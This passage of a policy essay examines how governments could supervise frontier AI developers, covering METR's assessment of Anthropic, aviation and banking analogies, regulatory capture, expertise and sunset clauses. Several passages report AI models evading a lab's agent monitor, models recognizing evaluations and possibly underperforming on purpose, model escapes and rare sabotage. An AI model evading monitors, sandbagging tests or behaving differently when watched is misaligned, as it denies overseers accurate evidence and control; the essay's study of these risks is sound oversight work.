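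This is more access than any of the American regulators described so far would have by right, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Martino Lena notes that the company's promise to host evaluators came only days after it withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute. She argues that work regulators ought to do now depends on companies' good faith.

Shorter visits have also found problems. In a review published in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. A state official reading OpenAI's safety framework would have had little chance of discovering this gap. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement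 learning runs for its most capable models.

A third proposal would give the job to an industry-funded body. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the process was shown to work, it would be required for any model released in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

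Industry money could pay for people whom an agency like CAISI struggles to afford. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost their reputations in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can have conflicts of interest too. The article therefore proposes that only neutral sources fund decisions about what counts as safe, while companies could pay for shared testing tools.

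Hassabis's plan is also narrower than supervision as Wills describes it. A body that sees each model for 30 days before release would learn little about how the company had used it internally over the previous six months. Its staff might become excellent testers without learning how the company makes decisions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its largest investigation so far, METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The speedup matters for safety because a company that hands more of its research to its models will have less time to check each model before it helps build the next. METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. The project was separate from the October agreement to host six METR employees.

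#### Access and findings

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, internal staff surveys and documents on what its models had contributed to research. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, though the agreed questions left out some especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, the company refused to provide relevant information. These details come from METR's own description, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

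METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

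The access raised METR's index figure above Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7, which used an earlier model, because METR could include newer, unreleased models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so even specialists learned something important from the access.

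METR had the expertise to discount the most dramatic productivity figure, which a less experienced official might have repeated. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model reported that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

#### The August risk report

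Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that speed up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The company plans to make its models harder to steal and monitor all its internal AI development by the time it reaches this point, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

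METR compared the public report with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could say by how much. METR's estimate for October doesn't by itself prove the August report wrong, because that report describes events only up to July 15, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes.

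In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, describe its access and disclose that those conclusions depended on redacted material.

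| Question | What METR examined | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | Test scores for released and unreleased models, with sample tasks | The index estimate and its margin of error, but nobody outside can rerun the tests on unreleased models |
| How much of this is due to AI? | Research and computing data, staff surveys, internal documents and interviews | METR's estimate of about 80% and some supporting evidence, without most of the reasoning |
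| Will anything slow progress in the next year? | Internal data on algorithms, computing and training data | METR's statement that it saw no major obstacle, without most of the analysis |
| Was the August report accurate? | The public and private versions, and other unpublished data | METR's verdict, without a detailed comparison |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious safety argument, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't tell which redactions are for safety and which are for commercial advantage. METR's earlier *Frontier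 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, needed far fewer redactions, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, they hid nothing important to its conclusions.

A government supervisor could have required Anthropic to provide the information METR did not get. It might also have raised the understatement with the company before the August report came out. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full METR report, which would at least let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

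Even full access would have left considerable shared uncertainty. METR's team disagreed internally, and its view of possible obstacles to progress changed several times as more data arrived. The benchmarks mostly measure tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement in messier work.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.

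During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the plane's tail much further. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much of the work to delegate to Boeing did not. In a second report in 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

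The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of the system and judged the result catastrophic. Several of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. These representatives were supposed to look after the public's interest, but Boeing controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

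So the FAA had an information gap, even though it was formally in charge of the project and had representatives throughout it. It had engineers who could understand a flight-control system, but they can't have assessed a change they hadn't heard about. Stein and colleagues class aviation as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. The MAX inquiries suggest checking who actually reads the test results, not just who is formally responsible.

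After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA's reluctance to act became a problem. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already warned pilots, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

The lesson for AI supervisors is that a company's own risk team cannot replace an outside reviewer, however honest its members are. METR's employees are in a better position than Boeing's representatives because Anthropic does not pay their salaries. But aviation engineers had agreed on what counts as a catastrophic failure and how rare one must be, so investigators could show which of Boeing's assumptions were wrong. No such definitions exist for a model that may be hiding its abilities. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX,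 but no one can recall a model once its weights have been stolen or published.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own supervision of the bank.

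The supervisors had plenty of information. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had pointed out weaknesses in how it managed its cash, and in November 2022 they formally criticized how it measured interest-rate risk. They planned to downgrade its rating for that risk, but the bank collapsed first. They had also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement they never completed.

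The review found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as its assets tripled in two years. Better access would not have fixed the other problems it found. It described the supervisory approach as "too deliberative", with staff collecting more and more evidence in search of consensus. Employees told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion.

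Supervisors of AI companies would face the same temptation to wait for one more test, and waiting would be easier to justify. A bank examiner can calculate roughly how much a bond portfolio will lose if interest rates rise by two percentage points, but nobody can calculate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a company lets a new model run its experiments. Seven months is also a long time in AI, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in about four months.

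One way to force earlier action is to fix some responses in advance. For example, a law might require a developer to stop using a model for research if it has not corrected a serious monitoring failure within 30 days, unless the supervisor explains in writing why the use may continue. Officials would still have to decide what counts as serious, but delay would no longer be the easiest choice. The drawback is that they would sometimes stop the use of a safe model.

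### Guarding against capture

Supervision makes regulatory capture more likely because officials spend years with the same people, have a lot of discretion and do much of their work in secret. Wills suggests several precautions from other industries, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised.

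#### Rotation

The evidence for rotation is fairly good, although it comes from outside AI. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the same factory before. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal examiners, who take turns inspecting many American banks, and found that the federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. This shows how much the result can depend on who does the inspection, though it doesn't prove that the state examiners were captured.

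Rotation also destroys some of the knowledge that dedicated supervisors are supposed to build. Silicon Valley Bank moved to a new supervisory team in early 2021, which did not issue its first ratings until August 2022. An AI regulator could reduce this loss by replacing a third of each team every year. It could also examine the same issue, such as protection of model weights, at every developer at the same time, so that each team can compare the company it supervises with the others.

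#### Separate funding

The best evidence on funding comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared ordinary auditors, whom factories chose and paid, with auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central pool. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers also rechecked some readings and later paid auditors for accuracy, so these results can't be attributed to separate funding alone. Short and colleagues likewise found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for its own audit.

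The industry can therefore fund reviewers as long as companies can't choose their reviewer or threaten its income. New York's levy on large developers broadly meets this condition. A FINRA-style body might too, if companies couldn't withhold their contributions after a bad result. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it model access and free computing credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It secured about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it could survive losing a company's goodwill. But it would struggle to do this kind of work without model access.

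#### Publication

There is less direct evidence that publication prevents capture. The best recent example is METR's assessment, in which METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report despite depending on the company for access. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and it had already promised to report on where it stood, so METR may have affected only the timing.

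Bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, partly because a published warning could start a run on the bank. Customers of an AI company have no deposits to withdraw, so an AI supervisor could safely publish much more, including its main conclusions, the company's unresolved problems and how long each has been open. If Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings had been public, someone would probably have asked why supervisors were taking so long.

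Publication is harder when the evidence would help competitors build more capable models. A supervisor could then publish a list of what it had withheld and why, much as METR described the kinds of evidence it could not share. The supervisor could also give the unredacted report to a second public body, whose own technical staff would check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

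## What expert qualifications and rights to information can supply

The American, European and British bodies described so far combine legal power, skilled staff and access to companies in very different ways.

| Body | Binding power | Expertise the law requires | Actual technical staff | Information received by right | Power to test models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None, though its parent, the Commerce Department, can restrict exports | None | A small specialist team, less than a third the size of AISI's | None | Only by agreement with developers |
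| Under Secretary for AI Security (US, proposed) | Rules on safety frameworks, model changes and IVOs; licensing of IVOs | None | None yet, and the bill provides no budget for any | Frameworks, model and incident reports, internal-use summaries, audits, IVO assessments | None, but can order an extra IVO assessment |
| DIGIT (New York) | Rules, mainly on reporting; small fines | None | First full-time hire was a lawyer; some DFS cybersecurity and AI staff help | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements | None |
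| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Almost none | None | Unclear; one recent hire worked on the Carnegie report | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Orders, fines, removal from the EU market | None for officials; current expertise and independence for its 60 outside advisers | About 40 people in the safety unit | Any information needed to check compliance, on request | Yes, including access to weights |
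| AISI (UK) | None | None | More than 100 | None | Only by agreement with developers |

None of these bodies has both strong legal powers and a large technical staff. AISI employs the most experts but can't compel anyone to act, while DIGIT and the proposed Under Secretary could write rules while employing hardly any engineers. The EU AI Office comes closest to combining the two, but it is small. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone judging the EU's rules must assess their legal force separately from the resources behind them, and the table suggests doing the same for the other bodies. The law requires expertise in only one case, and that requirement applies to outside advisers.

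Europe's two testing bodies are due to get more money. The British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The two AI Office units that handle compliance and frontier safety have 71 people, and the European Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. These may be mostly the same posts as the 38 that AP reported in July. If so, the Office has yet to fill most of them.

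### Requiring expertise by law

A legislature can set an expertise requirement for the head of an office, for its staff or for an advisory board. A requirement for the head is the easiest to write, and it would stop a government from giving the post to a party loyalist who knows nothing about AI. But the head spends much of the week on budgets, lawsuits and politicians, and can't read every filing.

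Expert qualifications are also hard to define in law. H.R. 9363 calls for suitable experience at CAISI but lets the Commerce Department decide what is suitable, so it rules out almost nobody. A stricter condition, such as five years spent building frontier models, would limit the choice to people who had worked for a handful of companies, most of which the office would oversee. This is easier for drug regulators because they can hire doctors who have never worked for a drug company.

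Technical staff matter more to the quality of the work, but legally requiring an agency to hire them doesn't ensure that it can. If Congress told the Under Secretary to employ 20 machine-learning engineers but provided no money, the posts would stay empty. Special pay rates and faster hiring help more, and H.R. 9363 offers some of both for up to 15 experts.

A law could also require an office to publish its technical staff's qualifications. According to tportal, the Commission is following its usual practice for junior officials in not naming most of the experts who will investigate AI companies. It could still describe their backgrounds, so that outsiders could tell whether anyone in the unit had tested a frontier model.

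In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel points out that governments can set up advisory boards quickly and cheaply. A board can also attract scientists who would never take a government job. However, officials may ignore its advice, and whoever picks the members can shape that advice. Von Knebel's example is the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote widely praised ethics guidelines. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. The group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens to produce what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

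Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators partly address the problem of ignored advice by publishing a table that explains why they accepted or rejected each comment on a proposed rule. The FRONTIER Act could require an Under Secretary who overrules an expert panel to publish a similar explanation. That would cost almost nothing, and an official with no technical staff would find it hard to write a convincing one.

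### Whether experts decide better

Training seems to help inspectors notice problems. In Short, Toffel and Hugill's study of factory audits, less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations. Training may also help judges, who settle technical disputes without being specialists. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, found that American antitrust decisions were appealed less often when the judge had received basic training in economics. An appeal is only a rough sign of a bad decision, and neither study concerns AI. But the judges' training was only basic, so even modest training may be worthwhile.

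Officials who notice a problem still have to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had seen many of its weaknesses but moved too slowly, and requiring them to know more about banking would not have made them act faster.

### Pay and careers

People usually blame low pay for the shortage of AI experts in government, but some public bodies recruit well. The US Government Accountability Office reported "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in 2025 and blamed uncompetitive pay, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). The EU AI Office, however, hired 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower pay.

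Early access to unreleased models is part of AISI's appeal, whereas an engineer at DIGIT would receive only short summaries. A right to test models might therefore help an office recruit staff and give them better evidence, but it would not make up for a salary several times lower than a lab's.

Many experts who join a regulator will later want to work in industry, and critics worry that they will go easy on future employers. The research that von Knebel summarizes is mixed. Some studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness demonstrates competence. An official who hopes for such a job also has a reason to learn the subject thoroughly. But there is evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of its interests during their last year in office.

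Both findings could be true, since officials build a reputation over many years but have the most to gain from doing favors just before they leave. In that case, the best precaution is to stop officials from handling a company's file as soon as they start discussing a job there. A long ban on industry work after they leave would also protect against favors, but von Knebel points out that it may deter good applicants.

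Someone who holds a public post and an industry job at the same time has a more obvious conflict. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government thought some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal. ARIA doesn't regulate Anthropic, but much of the research it funds involves AI.

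### Recent experience or independence

Regulators and review boards can make former industry employees more independent by waiting a few years before hiring them, but their knowledge goes out of date faster in AI than in most fields. A banker who left the industry three years ago still understands how a bond portfolio loses money, but an engineer who left a frontier lab in 2023 never worked there with models that can run experiments on their own.

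An office can avoid some conflicts of interest by dividing the work. An engineer who recently left OpenAI could teach colleagues how labs train models and help test Google's models, while someone with no ties to either company made the decisions. The arrangement is imperfect because the engineer may still own OpenAI shares or be inclined to find fault with a rival.

Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to another organization for a fixed period, bring in people with recent experience. Britain's civil service borrows private-sector experts this way, and Canada's exchange program aims to bring 50 outside leaders into government from technology, finance and other fields. But an engineer on loan from a lab will soon go back, so an AI regulator couldn't safely let them read other companies' confidential reports. They could still help write better questions for companies to answer in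 those reports.

Singapore also sends civil servants to work in private companies. An official who spent six months at a lab would learn things that never appear in a filing, but might be reluctant to act against former colleagues.

Fellowships funded by universities or charities can bring in researchers who have never worked for a lab, though many of them will never have seen an unreleased model either. Von Knebel warns that temporary experts can leave an agency more dependent on outsiders if it doesn't retain their knowledge. A fellow who builds a good test should therefore work alongside a permanent employee who can run it the following year.

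### Facts a regulator needs before it can ask

Information rights are the other main remedy, but Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in them. Normally, an official establishes that a law covers some activity, then demands documents, checks compliance and enforces the rules. But if a company uses a model only internally, it alone knows how much computing went into the model, what the model can do and how staff use it. The official needs those facts to show that the law applies, but cannot demand them until that has been shown.

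The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, has this problem. It would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would receive. But officials would have to know whom to ask. The bill also prohibits developers from deploying a model without complying, but counts a model as deployed only once people outside the company can use it. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years, in breach of the law, and the department would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower.

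In Europe, the dispute is over which models the AI Act covers. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act reaches many internal models because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". They also think the Act's exemption for scientific research should not apply to a company using AI to speed up work on its commercial models. A Commission official reads the Act more narrowly, according to Punto Informatico. On that reading, the Commission can ask about a model in testing only after the model has escaped, even though earlier questions might have prevented the escape.

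Legislatures can break the circle by making companies come forward. New York requires large developers to register, and the EU requires companies to report models trained above a computing threshold. California has no register. New York's register identifies the developers, but officials mostly know who they are already, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. It doesn't show what each company is running. A more useful register would list every model above the threshold, released or not. The office would also need the power to ask any company with enough computing capacity whether it had trained one.

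A dishonest company could still leave a model off the list, so regulators also need tips from employees. The Commission has launched a confidential reporting tool for tech workers, according to AP. Kwon and Casper caution that an employee has to recognize the problem, realize that it matters to regulators and accept the risk to their career. California's protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed an unreported model while fixing a server might not qualify.

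### Selective disclosure and unread reports

A company can obey a disclosure rule and still mislead the regulator. Von Knebel describes how it could hand over only the evidence that helps it, or overwhelm officials with complicated material. If a developer ran ten tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and two had worrying results, an accurate report on only the other eight would hide those results from the regulator.

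The regulator can ask for a list of every test the company started, including those it abandoned, and then demand the full logs for a few of them. The EU AI Office did something similar when it followed its scientific panel's advice and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. But choosing the right logs requires someone who knows which tests are the most revealing.

The timing of reports also leaves gaps. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, yet the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. The next quarterly summary won't include the test data.

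More reports don't help an office that lacks the staff to evaluate them. Suppose ten developers each send four internal-use summaries, six model reports and five incident reports a year, for a total of 150 documents. If an engineer needs three days to check each one properly, the work takes 450 days, or about two full-time engineers. An office without engineers would still receive all 150, and if something went wrong, a company could truthfully say that it had told the regulator. Such an office would learn more from 15 reports chosen at random and checked by a hired specialist.

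Outsiders can read public documents, but companies can afford to comment on a proposed rule in much more detail than a small nonprofit can. Canada's energy regulator pays nonprofits and individuals to study the likely effects of projects and take part in its hearings. An AI office could likewise pay university researchers to examine safety frameworks. California would benefit most, since its law relies heavily on the public to notice bad frameworks.

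### Disclosure and shared uncertainty

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as designing a new experiment. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work fluently with specialists but can't do it themselves. Collins gained interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, other physicists could not reliably tell which answers were his.

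Much of a regulator's work requires only interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field with its specialists without being able to do their work. An official who has talked with model testers for two years may know that a one-day test is too short, even without being able to design a longer one. This is encouraging for an office like DIGIT, whose first full-time hire is a lawyer. But people gain this expertise by spending time with specialists, and reading filings is a poor substitute. If most of those specialists work at the labs, officials will also pick up the labs' assumptions.

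Contributory experts can try to find out things that nobody yet knows. AISI employs many of them, but they still can't say how far to trust a safety test. In December 2026, the institute reported that a model it tested before release often considered that it might be under evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, also from AISI, that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

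AI companies also lack some information about their own models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has said its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly on it, for example to improve its chances of release.

Rost concludes that transparency stops being the right remedy at this point. That goes a little too far, because companies hold records that can show how misleading a test is. In November, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar real coding work, taken from anonymized logs. The test measured whether a model respected warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results:

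- All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points.
- In their written reasoning, the models mentioned that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.
- When a model guessed correctly what the test was about, it respected the warning 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, the figure was 23%.

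The last result makes sense because a model that suspects a trick may treat a genuine warning as part of it. The test made the models look less safe than they were, which is the opposite of what most people fear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. However, the real cases only roughly matched the test cases, and six models is a small sample.

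A regulator could not have made this comparison from test results alone, because the comparison also required OpenAI's logs. With a right to such records and suitable privacy protections, it could require the same comparison from every developer. Some apparent shared uncertainty is therefore an information gap. The outside review of OpenAI's agent monitoring is a simpler case, because good access was enough to reveal the gaps. Rost writes that the theory would be in trouble if disclosure could remove the secrecy around a highly capable system, and this looks like at least a partial example.

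Logs are much less useful for rare events. If a model sabotages its developer once in a million tasks, a year of records might contain no examples, or one that nobody noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use, and that its monitors can miss misbehavior. Researchers also can't count suspicions that a model never writes down. For these questions, an office has to pay for new experiments, and in the meantime it should treat a clean test result as weak evidence.

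### The case against regulating in ignorance

Some scholars think this ignorance is a reason for governments not to write binding rules at all. Their argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described the knowledge a society uses as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals. No central planner can collect it, partly because much of it is tacit and people often don't know what they want until they have to choose.

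Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, applies this to AI, arguing that to write a good rule, lawmakers would need to know both the science and what risks and trade-offs millions of people would accept. When buying fire insurance for a new house, in Dickinson's example, even the buyer didn't know how much coverage was right until the moment of decision. The science can also remain unsettled, as researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people after at least a century of study. A legislature that turns its best guess about AI into a rule punishes anyone who tries something different, even if the guess is wrong.

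This is a serious objection to relying on expertise requirements, because even an office of excellent engineers would lack the dispersed knowledge. The office would also have to ask the big companies for help, which would recommend rules that suit themselves. Dickinson would rather leave new technology mostly to courts, which can apply old principles of negligence and fraud to one case at a time. Courts don't always need to understand the technology fully. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a federal court let the case proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the precise software fault.

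The usual reply is that choosing not to regulate is also a decision made without knowing the risks. If Congress passes nothing, companies will still decide whether to release dangerous models, and they don't know the probability of a disaster either. Cass Sunstein, whom Dickinson cites against excessive caution, argued that a principle of avoiding risk gives no guidance when both acting and waiting are risky. The same objection applies to a general presumption against new rules.

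Hayek's argument also works best where people can learn from small mistakes and prices reflect what they learn. An engineered pandemic could kill people who had never bought anything from the AI company involved, so its prices wouldn't reflect the danger to them, and nobody could learn safely by trial and error. Courts would act only after the deaths, and no company could pay compensation for millions of them. The most important facts about frontier models are also far less scattered than the knowledge Hayek described, and the few companies that hold them could hand them over.

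Dickinson's objection is strongest where a rule depends on what the wider public will do with AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Those benefits depend on how hospitals, schools and programmers will use the model, which they haven't decided yet. The objection is also strong against requiring every company to pass one particular test, because models may learn to recognize it. It is much weaker against incident reporting or a register of models, because officials need to know little before they introduce these and learn more from the results.

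The reply about inaction also has limits, because it means that lawmakers must justify doing nothing but doesn't show which rule they should adopt. Officials who don't know whether a test works can't use their ignorance as a reason to require it. The reply is most convincing where waiting could do permanent damage and lawmakers could easily withdraw a rule that proved useless. Requiring better protection for model weights is a good example, since no one can recall stolen weights. Dickinson doubts that governments correct their mistakes that easily, because rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid updating their rules.

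## Sunset and review clauses

A legislature can schedule the correction of mistakes in a law when it passes the law, though Dickinson doubts that governments correct their mistakes easily. A sunset clause ends a law, power or order on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a law or rule at set times but leaves it in force. Both can limit how long a bad decision lasts, though they don't help lawmakers make a better decision initially.

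Suppose a state makes developers run a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge, at a total cost of $50 million a year, and researchers soon find that models recognize the test. With a two-year sunset, the requirement costs $100 million unless lawmakers renew it. Without one, the spending continues until enough lawmakers vote to repeal the requirement. A sunset can't undo damage that has already happened, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, and it doesn't help when lawmakers fail to pass a law that is needed.

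### Who has to act

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces temporary laws to the colonial legislatures and the first Congresses, and notes that laws which expire unless Congress acts still make up a significant part of its work. Opponents of a permanent federal law normally need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature to repeal it, while supporters of a temporary law need the same to keep it. Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, so a sunset clause gives opponents a lot of power.

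A clause can also make continuation, rather than expiry, the default. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish automatic expiry from clauses under which the legislature gives positive or negative authorization. The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's computing threshold is close to the negative kind, because it continues unless the Parliament or the member states object.

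The effect of a time limit depends on what expires. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is unusual because its expiry can lead to more regulation.

| What has the time limit | If nobody acts | Who has to act to change that | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law or program | It ends | Supporters, by passing a renewal | The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program |
| A delegated power | It ends or continues, depending on the clause | Supporters or opponents | The Commission's power over the EU threshold, which continues |
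| A single order | It ends | The official, by making a new finding | A final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
| Preemption of state law | States regain their powers | Companies and others who want one national rule, by getting Congress to renew it | The Great American AI Act draft |
| Nothing, but officials must review or report | The rule stays as it is | Anyone who wants a change | California's review of its definitions; New York's annual report |

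A duty to review puts the least pressure on officials and legislators, because the legislature can ignore even a thorough report. But it also does the least damage if they are too busy to act when the review is due.

### How quickly evidence goes out of date

The right interval for a sunset or review clause depends on how fast the facts behind the rule are changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), written for METR, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On new, harder tasks, mostly in software, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

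If that pace held, task length would double every 3.6 months and grow about tenfold in a year.

| Period | Growth in task length | Clause with that period |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.3-fold | Longest life of a provisional emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | Life of a final emergency order before renewal |
| 180 days | 3-fold | Deadline for the Under Secretary's first rules |
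| 1 year | 10-fold | Reviews of the FRONTIER Act's framework rules and California's definitions; New York's annual report |
| 2 years | 100-fold | Reviews of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | Limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act draft |

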